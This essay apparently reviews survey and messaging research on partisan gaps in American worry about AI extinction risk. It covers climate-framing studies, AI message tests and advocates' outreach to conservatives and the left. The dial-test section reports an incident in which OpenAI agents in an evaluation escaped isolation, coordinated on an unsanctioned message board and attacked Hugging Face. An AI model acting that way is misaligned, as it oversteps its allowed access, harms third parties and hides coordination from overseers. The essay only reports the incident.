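OpenAI's reputation score was 1 point higher among Republicans than among Democrats in 2024 and 12 points higher in 2026, according to Axios, which publishes a ranking of well-known companies with the Harris Poll. The gap also widened for Nvidia, Meta, X and TikTok. In the 2026 survey, 44% of Republicans said their opinion of AI had become more positive over the past year, compared with 35% of Democrats.

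Anthropic, a direct competitor of OpenAI, had a gap of only 1 point. It had refused to let the government use its technology for mass surveillance of Americans or fully autonomous weapons, and Trump had ordered federal agencies to stop using its products (The Washington Times, 2026). Democrats may therefore distrust companies they associate with Trump more than they distrust AI.

However, one company is weak evidence for this. Anthropic first appeared in the ranking in 2026, so its gap before the dispute is unknown. Democrats also did not rate Anthropic far higher than Republicans did, as we would expect if party loyalty alone decided these scores. A company's reputation also depends on more than safety, so a person could dislike OpenAI without fearing that its products will kill people.

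### Why liberals became more worried

The simplest version of the party-cue theory, in which people adopt the views of their own leaders, poorly explains opinion about AI. Trump dismissed the danger, yet conservatives' worry about extinction fell by only one point between 2023 and 2026. By contrast, when he played down COVID-19, Republican concern about the virus fell by 16 points in about three weeks.

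Disagreement among Republicans could explain the difference. Barber and Pope cite research by Alexander Agadjanian in which a party's cues had less effect when people also received conflicting information from within the party. Trump's "hoax" remark was also at most a few weeks old when YouGov took its September 2026 poll. His supporters may also have followed him on a pause while keeping their own view of the danger, since their support for a pause fell much more than conservatives' worry did.

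A reaction against the other party's leader fits the rise in worry among liberals better. Most of that rise probably came after March 2025, when Trump was already president and committed to rapid AI development. The left was already ahead by 9 points in early 2026, when few Democratic leaders had taken a strong stand, so liberals were probably not just repeating their own leaders. Merkley and Stecula found the same kind of reaction among Republicans on climate change, and Democrats' worry about the climate also rose after Trump first took office.

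News of AI systems misbehaving might also have raised worry, but both sides could hear it, so it can't explain the gap unless something else changed how they responded. It may still have contributed. Suppose that incidents raised worry equally on both sides, and that politics then pushed liberals up and conservatives down by equal amounts. The actual changes of +19 and −1 would require

incidents: (19 − 1) / 2 = 9 points

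politics: (19 + 1) / 2 = 10 points

On those assumptions, conservatives' worry stayed flat because Trump's reassurance almost offset the alarming news. Nobody has tested the assumptions, but the example shows that a steady level of worry doesn't prove conservatives ignored the news or their president.

Distrust of companies close to the administration would explain the timing and Anthropic's small gap. *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026), which surveyed people in seven countries, provides some evidence against this explanation. People who saw AI as a high risk were more likely to support regulation, but neither trust in technology firms nor political ideology made a significant difference. However, support for regulation is not the same as worry, and averages across seven countries could hide a different pattern in the United States.

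Liberals who thought AI dangerous but expected the government to control it might also have reasonably concluded that they had more to fear under a president who rejects controls. In early 2025, Democrats already had less trust than Republicans in the United States to regulate AI. This thermostatic explanation predicts nearly the same poll results as a reaction against Trump, but it does not depend on liberals disliking him.

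The evidence suggests that liberals were responding at least partly to Trump's position, because incidents alone should have worried both sides. It does not show whether they were reacting to Trump himself, his policy or the companies he supports.

### Data that would separate the explanations

| Main cause of the liberal rise | What else should be true | A direct test |
|---|---|---|
| Reaction against Trump | Liberals who follow politics closely became worried first | Tell a random half of respondents what Trump thinks, then ask everyone how worried they are |
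| AI incidents | Worry rose within days of each incident, among conservatives too | Ask the same question daily before and after an incident |
| Distrust of companies close to the administration | Liberals worry less about AI from a company in conflict with it | Vary the company that the question names |
| Doubt that the government will act | Strict rules would reassure liberals even if Trump imposed them | Describe strict rules to everyone, and name Trump as their author to a random half |

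YouGov could start by publishing monthly trends from the answers it already has, with separate figures for people who follow politics and people who don't. Surveying the same people repeatedly would also show whether liberals became worried about AI or worried people began to call themselves liberal.

The experiments would have to be large. If about half of respondents are worried, the number of people needed in each group to detect a 5-point change with 80% power is about

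n = 2.80² × 2 × 0.25 / 0.05² ≈ 1,570

so testing one cue against no cue would take over 3,000 liberals, and as many conservatives again to find out whether they react differently.

*Artificial Intelligence and Political Polarization* is a related randomised online experiment, scheduled to run from August to November 2026. Participants reflect on one aspect of their identity, such as their economic position, and then divide $100 among organisations that deal with different effects of AI. The experiment measures views on inequality, job retraining, national security and discrimination, so it will provide little evidence about views on extinction.

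Trump could also provide a test if he changed his mind and supported a slowdown. The party-cue explanation predicts that conservatives would then become more worried and some liberals less worried. The thermostatic explanation also predicts less worry among liberals, but only once they believed he would carry out the slowdown.

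## Experiments that reword a warning for conservatives or liberals

Advocates can choose how to word a warning, even though they can't control what party leaders say. Researchers first used messages about pollution and climate change to test whether conservatives respond better to appeals to their own values.

### Purity in place of harm

Feinberg and Willer (2013), in *The moral roots of environmental attitudes*, suspected that environmentalists were failing to persuade conservatives because they talked mostly about harm, which matters more to liberals according to moral foundations theory. Coders rated 51 online videos and 232 newspaper opinion articles from 0 to 6 on how much they drew on each of the theory's five values. Harm scored highest in both (3.66 in the videos and 2.47 in the articles), and purity lowest (2.21 and 1.24).

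To test whether different language would work better, they recruited 308 people in American cities through Craigslist and randomly gave each person one of three texts. The harm text described the destruction of nature and asked people to protect it, with pictures of tree stumps and a barren coral reef. The purity text described contamination and asked people to clean and purify the environment, with pictures of someone drinking dirty water and a forest covered in garbage. The third text was a history of neckties.

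Among the more conservative participants, those who read the purity text were the most favourable to environmental protection. The table shows how many points higher they scored than the others on the questionnaire's scales.

| Measure | Purity text compared with harm text | Purity text compared with neckties |
|---|---|---|
| Attitude to protecting the environment | 0.60 | 0.39 |
| Support for environmental laws | 0.56 | 0.29 (not significant) |
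| Belief in global warming | 0.64 | 0.42 |

Liberals' attitudes were about the same whichever text they read. After reading the purity text, liberals and conservatives no longer differed significantly in their attitudes or their support for environmental laws, though they still differed on global warming. The purity text also disgusted conservatives more than the harm text did, and this greater disgust statistically accounted for part of the purity text's effect.

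The comparison with the harm text makes the purity text look more persuasive than it was. Subtracting one column from the other shows that conservatives who read about harm scored 0.21 to 0.27 points lower than those who read about neckties, a text with no environmental message. That gap accounts for between a third and a half of the purity text's lead over the harm text.

The "more conservative" participants were also close to the political centre. The sample averaged 3.06 on a scale from 1 (extremely liberal) to 7 (extremely conservative). Feinberg and Willer calculated their results for someone one standard deviation (1.32 points) above that average, at 4.38, which is barely to the right of the midpoint of 4. The experiment therefore provides little evidence of how a strong conservative would respond.

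Feinberg and Willer suggest that conservatives may have thought the writer of the purity text was a fellow conservative, in which case the text worked much like a party cue.

### Attempts to repeat the result

*Do Environmental Messages Emphasising Binding Morals Promote Conservatives’ Pro-Environmentalism?* (Kim, Hammond and Milfont, 2023) reviews four later studies that supported moral reframing. Çavdar found that a purity message also narrowed the political gap in environmental attitudes in Turkey. Kidwell and colleagues increased conservatives' intentions to recycle by appealing to civic duty and the advice of important leaders. Wolsko and colleagues used similar appeals to patriotism and duty, and narrowed the political gap in climate attitudes, donations and intentions to conserve. Hurst and Stern told people that relying on foreign oil threatened national security, which made conservatives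 more willing to move away from fossil fuels but hardly affected what they intended to do themselves.

Most of these studies compared a message based on conservative values with one based on liberal values. This leaves open whether the conservative version attracted conservatives or the liberal version put them off. Kim and colleagues instead compared a plain environmental message with three others, which appealed to loyalty to the country, respect for authority or the purity of nature. In a pilot study with 96 people, between 64% and 70% correctly identified the value behind each message.

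The preregistered main experiment had 705 American participants. None of the three messages did more than the plain one to narrow the gap between left and right, either in intentions to conserve or in willingness to receive more information. The experiment differed from the 2013 one, which measured attitudes and beliefs, and intentions may be harder to change. But the null result matters because advocates usually want people to act.

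Other ways of tailoring messages to conservatives have also produced inconsistent results. Baldwin and Lammers found that conservatives responded better to environmental messages about restoring the past than to messages about the future, but Kim and colleagues cite two later studies that failed to reproduce some of their findings. Kim and colleagues also cite two studies in which attributing a message to a conservative source did not help, though other researchers have reported that it does.

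### Other reasons for the same policy

Some advocates avoid moral language and offer a different practical reason to act, such as jobs. *Simple re-framing unlikely to boost public support for climate policy* (Bernauer and McGrath, 2016) tested this in two experiments with a total of 1,664 Americans. Participants read a text that justified climate policy either by the climate risks it would reduce or by its benefits for the economy, communities or health. They then said how much they supported government policy, what they would do themselves and how active they would be as citizens.

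The justification had no consistent effect on any of the answers, either among all participants or within groups divided by party or by climate scepticism. In the first experiment, some of the alternative justifications even seemed to reduce support for climate policy among people who did not think climate change was serious, though this result was not statistically significant.

In these experiments, the usual warning about climate risk did about as well as the alternatives, and the researchers advised policymakers to keep using it. Because the experiments compared the alternatives with that warning, the results don't show that every message is useless. They are encouraging for people who would rather describe a danger plainly than promote the remedy as a way to create jobs.

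Bernauer and McGrath think most people have already heard so many arguments about the climate that one more paragraph does little to change their views. They expect wording to matter more to people who know little about a subject or have weak opinions on it. If they are right, wording could matter more in a warning about AI or engineered viruses than in one about the climate, at least until people have heard many such warnings.

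### Larger comparisons of climate messages

Because small studies can miss or exaggerate effects, researchers have begun to run "megastudies", which test many messages at once on a large sample. Voelkel, Ashokkumar and colleagues (2026) tested the ten most-cited climate messaging strategies in *A registered report megastudy on the persuasiveness of the most-cited climate messages*. The journal accepted their plan before they had any results.

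In a test on 13,544 Americans, six of ten messages about climate change shifted several attitudes by 1 to 4 percentage points. The effects differed little between the parties, and no message increased donations to environmental causes. Messages about the scientific consensus were the most effective at convincing people that the world has warmed, according to the Stanford Woods Institute for the Environment's *How to talk about climate change across political divides*.

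ScienceUpFirst's *A registered report megastudy on the persuasiveness of the most cited climate messages* found that a message about protecting the purity of American land was also among the more persuasive. Robb Willer, who helped run the 2013 purity experiment, also co-led the megastudy. Purity may therefore be a good theme for a climate message, but since party made little difference, it probably works about as well on Democrats as on Republicans. An advocate could use it without first finding out the audience's party.

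Even this megastudy could have missed modest party differences for a single message. Suppose that the researchers had divided participants equally among ten messages and a control group, that half of each group were Democrats and half Republicans, and that answers had a standard deviation of 25 points on a 100-point scale. Each party would then have had about 616 people per group. The smallest difference between the parties' responses that the study could detect with 80% power would be

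2.80 × 25 × √(4 / 616) ≈ 5.6 points

A message that raised Republicans' support by 4 points and Democrats' by 1 could easily have gone undetected, but one that shifted Republicans' support by 10 points without changing Democrats' would have been detected.

*A megastudy of behavioral interventions* (Goldwert, Constantino and colleagues, 2026) provides some support for tailored messages. The study tested 17 ways of encouraging public, political and financial action on the climate, chosen from about 60 proposals. Feinberg, Willer and a colleague submitted one that asked people to protect America's natural wonders from pollution. The Stanford Daily's *Collective climate action is driven by positive messaging, Stanford research finds* (2026) reports that this message persuaded Republicans to take financial action, such as donating or committing to sell investments in fossil fuels.

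But a message with no particular appeal to conservatives also moved Republicans to take financial action. It told people that collective action had worked before, could work again and would make them feel good. It was the most consistently effective of the 17 messages across the different kinds of action. So Republicans who donate after reading about purity may not be responding to a specifically conservative value.

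The largest comparison covered 63 countries. Anthropocene Magazine's *The first megastudy of climate messages hints at what motivates different audiences* (2024) describes how Vlasceanu and almost 250 other researchers tested climate messages against each other with more than 59,000 participants. The sample averaged about 940 people per country. If the study had used one message, one control group and equal numbers of people on the left and right, the margin of error on the difference between the two sides' responses in a typical country would be about 13 points. The real margin is wider because the researchers tested several messages. Combining the countries reduces the margin but mixes together people for whom "left" and "right" mean different things.

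A report described in CleanTechnica's *Fixing climate communications* (2026) gives a much larger figure. Based on six years of message testing, it concludes that the best of eleven messages moved right-leaning audiences by 12 percentage points, more than any other audience. Messages about direct consequences, such as damage to people's finances or health, worked nearly twice as well as messages about jobs and innovation.

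The figure of 12 points is probably too high, because the top-scoring message in a test usually owes part of its score to chance. Suppose that all eleven messages really moved people by 4 points, and that chance typically pushed each estimate 3 points up or down (a standard error of 3). The highest of the eleven estimates would then average about 9 points. An advocate who used that message in a campaign would get an effect of 4 points rather than 9, even if the researchers had made no mistakes.

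### Guessing what conservatives value

Advocates who tailor a message to conservatives need to know what conservatives care about most, and they can get this wrong. *Red, blue, and morally alike* (Reinero, Sinclair and colleagues, 2026) reports three experiments with 3,455 people that measured each participant's most important moral value instead of inferring it from their politics. Care and compassion was the most important value for most liberals and most conservatives.

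Climate messages that matched a person's top value modestly increased concern and support for climate policy among people of all political views. Messages that appealed to the wrong value backfired among moderates and conservatives. If the roofer in the earlier example puts care first, a speaker who appeals to purity because the roofer is conservative might do worse than one who knows nothing about his politics.

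This is hard to reconcile with the 2013 experiment, in which a message about harm had no effect on conservatives. One possible reason is that the message's pictures showed a dead reef, a felled forest and cracked land, and concern for nature is different from compassion for people. A warning of human extinction is about people, so it may already appeal to the value most conservatives put first.

### Advertisements in two congressional districts

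An obvious weakness of survey experiments is that participants have agreed to read whatever the researchers show them. Matthew Goldberg and three colleagues instead bought a month of online advertising in Missouri's second congressional district and Georgia's seventh. They chose these districts because both had a solid mix of Republicans and Democrats, according to Good Morning America's *Tailoring climate change messaging for conservatives could shift understanding of crisis*.

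Scimex's *Clue Republicans in on climate change with the carrot, not stick* describes a climate change video campaign based on the idea that people are easier to persuade when both the message and the messenger fit their values and identity. An advertising company used statistical models to find conservatives with middling views on climate change and showed them the videos as often as possible in selected ZIP codes, Grist reported.

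*Tailored messaging increases understanding of climate change* (2021) reports a survey of 1,600 residents before and after the campaign. Republicans' understanding of the dangers of climate change rose by several percentage points, and more of them accepted that humans were causing it. That is a respectable result for advertisements that people could ignore, and repetition may have helped.

The campaign shows that advertising can reach Republicans, but not that tailoring made the difference, because the researchers did not run a comparison campaign with ordinary climate videos. The Journalist's Resource notes that the videos also convinced some Democrats, which would be surprising if they had worked only by appealing to conservative identity. The company also avoided the firmest sceptics, so the result may not apply to them.

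### Asking people to choose between warnings about AI

Research on messages about AI is newer and mostly weaker. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) surveyed 1,063 Americans on 20 and 21 October 2025 to find out which of 18 messages would make people most likely to act, for instance by signing a petition or contacting a representative. The messages covered six themes: jobs, children, weapons of mass destruction, mental health, inequality and existential risk.

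They used best–worst choice, also called maximum difference scaling, in which respondents see a few messages at a time and pick the most and the least compelling. This avoids a common problem with ratings, where many people give everything a high score. The simplest way to score a message is to subtract the number of times people chose it as worst from the number of times they chose it as best, then divide by the number of times it appeared.

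| Message about | Chosen as best | Chosen as worst | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jobs | 5 | 1 | (5 − 1) / 10 = 0.4 |
| Children | 3 | 1 | (3 − 1) / 10 = 0.2 |
| Weapons | 1 | 3 | (1 − 3) / 10 = −0.2 |
| Extinction | 1 | 5 | (1 − 5) / 10 = −0.4 |

In the actual survey, each person answered 15 questions with four randomly chosen messages in each, so they saw every message about three times.

Messages about jobs scored highest on average. Messages about children also did well, and their scores varied least from one message to another. Existential risk scored lowest overall and was the worst or second-worst theme for most groups, although people aged 18 to 24 ranked it fourth of the six. Messages about weapons of mass destruction appealed mainly to Trump voters and the oldest respondents. These groups overlap, so age may explain part of what looks like a political difference.

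The preference for messages about weapons fits the earlier finding that Americans who worry about war and terrorism lean right. The preference might help an advocate choose an example, but a person can fear such weapons without thinking that humanity could go extinct.

Trippenbach and colleagues conclude that existential risk "is not an effective theme for engaging the public". Their method can't show this, because it measures which messages people prefer, not whether the messages change anyone's mind. Someone may pick the message about jobs as the most compelling because they already agree with it. If 50% of people supported strict safety rules before reading anything, 53% after reading about jobs and 60% after reading about extinction, the extinction message would be much more persuasive, but it could still finish last in a best–worst survey. To test persuasion, the researchers would have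 needed a control group and questions about people's opinions.

The scores are also relative, so comparing them between parties can mislead. For example, Trump voters might rate the weapons message 6 out of 10 and every other message 5, while Harris voters might rate it 7 and every other message 9. The weapons message would then rank first among Trump voters and last among Harris voters, even though Harris voters found it more compelling.

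The researchers are advocates from the Seismic Foundation, Blue State and the Centre for Future Generations. They take extinction risk seriously, but they argue in the same paper that campaigners should build a public movement around jobs and children, and they chose the messages that tested this strategy. They tried to make the messages similar in length, but three messages are a small sample of the ways to talk about a theme. One unpopular message about an AI therapist sharply lowered the average for mental health, and a clumsy sentence about extinction could have lowered the average for existential risk in the same way.

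### Dial tests before and after the Hugging Face incident

Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) describes focus groups held in July and August 2026 with conservative men, conservative women, liberal men and liberal women. In a dial test, people turn a dial up or down while listening to a speech to show how they feel about it. The researchers can see which sentences won over or lost the audience, and ask about them in the discussion afterwards.

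In the July round, the speech argued that people should worry about catastrophic risks because Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, who run AI companies, had warned about them. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives did not.

Republicans rated OpenAI's reputation higher than Democrats did in 2026, so distrust of AI companies does not obviously explain the difference. Musk had also worked for Trump, so conservatives were not hearing only from political opponents. Perhaps they suspected the executives of advertising how powerful their products were, or of seeking rules that would keep out smaller competitors. The difference could also be due to who happened to take part. In YouGov's 2023 wording experiment, citing the fears of technology leaders raised support for a pause by only 4 points among the public as a whole.

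For the August round, Engagious replaced the executives with an account of a real incident. In July 2026, OpenAI agents in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, the independent evaluator METR (2026) found that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated had communicated on an unsanctioned message board, and about 700 of them had joined the attack.

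Most participants had not heard of the incident, and many were horrified. According to Engagious, both liberals and conservatives had regarded catastrophic risks as conjecture in July but now found them plausible. This fits the idea from research on threat sensitivity that a concrete danger alarms people more than a vague one, but it isn't evidence that conservatives need concrete examples more than liberals do.

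The evidence is suggestive at best. Focus groups are small, Engagious does not report how many people took part, and people may voice opinions in a group that they would not hold alone. There was also no control group that heard the August speech without the Hugging Face story.

Engagious changed other parts of the speech at the same time. It dropped the claim that AI makes people dumber, which had been poorly received because users did not think it applied to them, and said instead that AI is dehumanising, which both sides received better. It also added an admission that the danger sounded like something from Hollywood, and participants responded by talking about *Terminator* and *2001: A Space Odyssey*. Any of these changes, or other news about AI between the two rounds, could have helped make the warning believable.

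The two sides differed more over remedies. Conservatives accepted regulation grudgingly and preferred specific measures to "more regulation", because they distrusted bureaucracy. They also worried more about China. Some of the men feared that China would not restrain itself if the United States did, though most of those men supported a binding international agreement. Some liberals doubted that companies would obey the rules or that the government would enforce them competently.

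In the July round, participants supported six policies, including safety testing and a "kill switch" for emergencies, whether or not they worried about catastrophe. An advocate who mainly wants those policies may not need to convince anyone that AI could cause extinction.

### Randomised tests of AI messages

A survey experiment in May 2024 came closer to measuring persuasion. Researchers recruited 3,165 Americans and gave each a mock news article about the benefits of AI, a mock article about its risks, or only a short definition of AI. On a seven-point scale, readers of the article about risks moved 0.67 points towards thinking that the risks outweigh the benefits. Their support for federal regulation rose by 0.21 points.

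These effects equal about 11% and 3.5% of the scale. The shift in opinion about risk is much larger than any in the American megastudy of the most-cited climate messages, which is to be expected if people are easier to persuade on subjects that are new to them. But the researchers removed people who spent less than 30 seconds on an article, and they could not apply this test to the control group, which had no article to read. This could have left more attentive people in the groups that read one, so part of the effect may not be due to the articles. The article about risks dealt with matters such as lost jobs, surveillance and errors, not extinction. The researchers left differences between kinds of people to later studies.

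An earlier experiment by Bingaman and colleagues (2021) did mention extinction. One group read a single sentence stating that AI brings many dangers, will disrupt lives and "could spell the end of humanity". Support for developing AI was 55% in that group, compared with 58% among people who read no such message and 59% among those who read a positive one. Since the sentence also mentioned other dangers, even this 3-point difference can't be attributed to the mention of extinction alone.

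FrameWorks Institute's *Framing the Social Implications of AI* (2026) describes a much larger project, with 8,255 participants. Of these, 7,867 took part in three randomised surveys between July 2022 and March 2023. They read a short message or nothing, then answered questions about AI and policies that might prevent it from causing harm. About 40% were Republican or leaned Republican, which is enough for a useful comparison between the parties. But all the messages were about AI and bias, such as the claim that AI can "amplify" society's prejudices. Conservatives may see bias as a left-wing subject, in which case their reactions would be a poor guide to how they would respond to a warning about human survival.

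In the project's pilot study of 250 people, defining AI as a computer process that finds patterns in data made people less likely to think of it as sentient or conscious. Advocates who want to discuss extinction without sounding like science fiction might start with such a definition, although it could also make it harder for listeners to imagine such a system escaping human control.

Kestin and Soares (2026), in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, measured responses to a full argument about extinction. Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, gave a 13-minute talk at Harvard in March 2026 based on the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. He then answered counterarguments from Kestin, a physicist, for about 35 minutes and took audience questions. Of the roughly 180 attendees, 89 completed surveys both before and after the event.

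Participants estimated the chance that AI would cause extinction or something similarly permanent if companies proceeded largely unimpeded. Their average estimate rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. Of the 15 people who had heard only a little about the subject, nine raised their estimates and none lowered them. Of ten self-described experts, two lowered their estimates and none raised them.

This event had no control group, and people who had just listened to Soares may have felt some pressure to agree with him. The audience was also far from typical, since 93% already thought the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. Kestin and Soares did not ask about party or ideology. The results suggest that a long and fairly balanced discussion can persuade newcomers, but a conservative audience with no prior interest in AI would be a much harder test.

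### Which differences between the parties are established

None of the AI studies shows that a particular message persuades one party more than the other. The finding that messages about weapons appeal to Trump voters reflects a difference in preference rather than persuasion, and the evidence that the executives' warnings fail with conservatives comes from a few focus groups. Both findings are worth testing, but neither is strong enough to base a campaign on.

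The evidence on climate messages is good enough to doubt that tailoring them matters much. Large differences in how the parties responded appeared mainly in small studies, and in the largest American test of persuasion, party mattered little. Democrats and Republicans start with very different opinions about the climate, but short messages seem to move them in the same direction and by similar amounts.

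To test an extinction warning properly, researchers would need four groups: Republicans who read the warning, Republicans who read something neutral, and the same two groups of Democrats. If about half of people support the policy in question, the number needed in each group to detect a 5-point difference between the parties' responses with 80% power is

n = 2.80² × 4 × 0.25 / 0.05² ≈ 3,140

or about 12,500 people in all. The climate results suggest that a realistic difference would be smaller. Detecting one of 3 points would take about 35,000 people, and a difference that small would hardly justify writing separate speeches for the two parties.

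## What advocates found when they addressed conservatives and liberals

Several people who worry about AI have argued their case to conservatives or to the left, and some have published what they said and how listeners responded. Their reports include details that are not in any survey, such as which remedies lawmakers suggested once they became alarmed. But the speakers usually wrote these reports themselves, and they had reasons to think the effort was worthwhile.

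### AE Studio's meetings with Republican lawmakers

*Making a conservative case for alignment* sets out the main arguments AE Studio put to Republicans. The company argued that conservatives want to preserve the institutions and achievements of their civilisation, and that losing control of AI could end all of them at once. It also invoked Herman Kahn, a RAND Corporation strategist in the 1950s who analysed how a nuclear war might unfold when most people refused to think about it. It presented work on AI risk as the same kind of hard-headed preparation.

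The third argument was that safety need not slow progress. Researchers call the performance a system loses when its developers make it safe an "alignment tax". AE Studio hoped for a negative tax, from techniques that make a system both safer and more useful. A government racing China would want such techniques anyway. The argument applies only to safety measures that also make systems more useful, and the essay concedes that the incoming government would not tolerate a large positive tax. If the most important precautions turn out to reduce performance, a lawmaker persuaded by this argument has no reason to support them.

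AE Studio reports meeting representatives of the House task force on AI, senior congressional staff and think-tank researchers. When it explained the basics, such as how little developers know about the inner workings of their models, the usual response was "oh shit, this seems like a big deal". Examples of poor security at AI companies and of Chinese theft made the matter seem urgent. The policymakers then began suggesting remedies themselves, including more money for the government's AI safety institute, and liked the idea of a research programme on the scale of the Manhattan Project.

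The essay names none of these people and does not say how many were unmoved. Policymakers are often polite to visitors, whether or not they agree with them. The research programme would have paid for neglected approaches to alignment, which is AE Studio's own line of work, as disclosed in a footnote. A Republican could also worry about Chinese theft without believing that AI might kill everyone. The essay judged Trump likely to sympathise with the basic concern, though it warned that he and his allies were unpredictable. By September 2026, he was calling such fears a hoax.

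One reader asked how many ordinary conservatives AE Studio had spoken to, and pointed out that the essay never mentioned Christianity. The company replied that it was trying to persuade policymakers in Washington, who are not typical conservatives. That is a fair defence of the pitch, but it makes the essay a poor guide to the likely responses of the roofer, or of the two thirds of Republicans who expect the end described in the Book of Revelation.

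### Geoffrey Miller at the National Conservatism Conference

Geoffrey Miller, a psychologist at the University of New Mexico, put religion at the centre of his appeal. He calls himself a conservative and has followed AI for 35 years. In September 2025 he spoke in Washington at a conference of national conservatives, who stress nation, faith and tradition. About 1,200 people had registered, including many who worked for the Trump administration. He published the text on LessWrong as *My talk on AI risks at the National Conservatism conference last week* (2025).

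Miller told the audience that artificial superintelligence was "a false god" that would ruin humanity's chances of survival, as well as education, work, marriage and religion. He covered extinction first but briefly, because he had found many people "weirdly unconcerned" about it, and spent most of the talk on what would happen if humanity survived. He said people who wanted strong borders were ignoring an invasion by alien intelligences that would take their jobs and never share their faith. He also predicted that husbands would stop being breadwinners, families would live on welfare, and young people would prefer artificial partners to human ones.

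He wanted the whole world to stop developing superintelligence immediately. He answered the objection that China would then build it first by saying that the two countries were racing off a cliff and would both stop once they understood this. He also wanted people to treat the developers of superintelligence as "traitors to our nation, apostates to our faith".

Miller called the talk "pretty successful". He got good questions, and conservative media followed up with him. A journalist from The Verge who covered the conference found nearly all the speakers deeply suspicious of the technology industry. This makes Miller's report more believable, but it also makes his achievement smaller, because much of the audience may have distrusted AI companies before he spoke. Nobody surveyed the listeners. Even if the talk changed their minds, it may have left them worried about marriage and work but no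 more worried about extinction.

The talk also angered people who share Miller's fear. He had grouped "Rationalists", the loose community around LessWrong, with venture capitalists and accelerationists as believers in a godlike AI. Kaj Sotala, a LessWrong user, wrote that he had expected to welcome an appeal to conservatives, but that this one demonised "much of the AI safety community itself". Sotala predicted that sympathetic listeners would discount the people who had worked hardest on the problem.

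Miller answered that regulation and treaties would not be enough, and that campaigners had to stigmatise everyone involved in building such systems. He thought technical safety research often helped companies look responsible while they kept building them. Another commenter defended him on different grounds, saying that he was attacking the attempt to build superintelligence and that the talk prepared conservatives to listen to researchers such as Nate Soares.

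Sotala was right that Miller's text grouped people who want to stop superintelligence with people who want to speed it up, although Miller had taken the extinction argument largely from the first group. It is less clear whether listeners drew the conclusion Sotala feared. Joe Allen of *War Room*, Steve Bannon's podcast, interviewed both Miller and Soares.

### *War Room* and other conservative outlets

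According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), Bannon had warned his audience about AI for more than a year before May 2026, emphasizing lost jobs. That month, he and more than 60 other Trump supporters broke with the White House's hands-off approach in a letter asking the president to have the government vet AI models before release.

Allen, who has written a book about AI and transhumanism, told Salon (2025) that the right varies widely, from the broadcaster Alex Jones, who takes the idea of a technological singularity "entirely too seriously", to ordinary conservatives who don't know or care about the technology. *Daily Signal Reporter Discusses White House’s AI Divide With Steve Bannon* (Perrotta, 2026) describes a *War Room* interview in which a White House correspondent counted four coalitions competing for Trump's attention on AI. One wanted to speed up development, and the other three were united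 against it. An advocate planning a speech for "conservatives" has to decide which of these people to address.

Some advocates have hardly tailored their argument. On The American Conservative's *TAC Right Now*, Soares gave the magazine's staff the thesis of his book, that companies were on track to build machines smarter than any human and that success would probably end humanity. He and his co-author, Eliezer Yudkowsky, met Bernie Sanders in February 2026, so people on both sides have heard the argument in its plain form. However, an invitation shows only that a host was interested, and a podcast's audience has chosen to listen to that host.

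### Appeals to the left

Sanders focuses on corporate power. He argues that a few very rich people, whom nobody elected, are making decisions that could endanger everyone and profiting from moving fast, so the public should take those decisions away from them. On this view, extinction is the worst case of a familiar injustice. When he floated a ban on superintelligence in September 2026, he said that humanity's future could not be left to "a handful of Big Tech oligarchs" (Walker, 2026, *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI*).

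Later that month Sanders and Greg Casar, a Democratic congressman from Texas, presented the bill (Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence*, 2026). It would ban superintelligence and pause work on other advanced systems until new safeguards are in place. Congress had still not acted by 2 December, when Sanders called AI a "national emergency" (Common Dreams' *Sanders Declares AI a 'National Emergency'*, 2026).

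Many on the left reject the warning because they distrust the same companies. Leigh Phillips's *AI Hype Is Real. So Is AI Risk* (Jacobin, 2026) describes their case. Critics such as the linguist Emily Bender and the sociologist Alex Hanna regard talk of extinction as "criti-hype", criticism that exaggerates a technology's power and so helps to sell it. They also think such talk distracts people from surveillance, data centres and the treatment of poorly paid data workers abroad. The socialist writer Richard Seymour called it a public relations game. Nathan Robinson, who publishes a left-wing magazine, asked how AI could kill everyone.

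Phillips, writing for a socialist readership, replied that the boy who cried wolf was wrong about the timing but that wolves exist. He pointed to the OpenAI agents that had broken into Hugging Face and to an Anthropic researcher who resigned and said the warnings were "not a marketing stunt". Phillips wanted unions and the state to confront the danger together.

People who share a value can still disagree about the risk. Sanders and Seymour both distrust technology billionaires, but Sanders concludes that the danger is real, while Seymour concludes that the billionaires invented it. The economist Daron Acemoglu takes a position between them. He told Salon that talk of superintelligence helps companies raise money, yet he signed the October 2025 call to prohibit superintelligence.

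Organisers who address workers often begin with issues other than extinction. Alex McCoy recruits on the left for Humans First, a campaign group that also includes Allen. In Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies*, McCoy says that worries about jobs, surveillance and children bring people to protests, and describes these problems as symptoms of the unaccountable power of investors and executives. A March 2026 march in San Francisco that focused more narrowly on superintelligence drew between a few dozen and a couple of hundred people.

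Unions have responded to the broader appeal. The American Federation of Teachers, the actors' union SAG-AFTRA and a technology institute of the AFL-CIO, the main American union federation, have endorsed a declaration that includes a ban on superintelligence. Liberals also became much more worried about extinction over the same period, but nobody has measured whether Sanders or the unions contributed to this.

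### Statements signed by both sides

Left and right first united on a narrower question than extinction, which was whether states could regulate AI. In 2025 Republicans added a provision to Trump's budget bill to stop states from doing so. Transformer's *How MAGA learned to love AI safety* lists Sanders, union leaders, religious conservatives, Bannon and the Republican congresswoman Marjorie Taylor Greene among the provision's opponents. The Senate removed it by 99 votes to 1. People could oppose the provision to protect children or the powers of the states, so the vote is weak evidence of their views on extinction.

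In October 2025, the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, published a statement calling for a prohibition on superintelligence until scientists broadly agreed that it would be safe and the public strongly supported it. Hardin (2026), in *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*, names Steve Bannon, the conservative broadcaster Glenn Beck, two evangelical leaders, and Barack Obama's former national security adviser Susan Rice among the first signatories. The Center for AI Safety called the signatories the broadest group ever to sign an open letter on AI safety.

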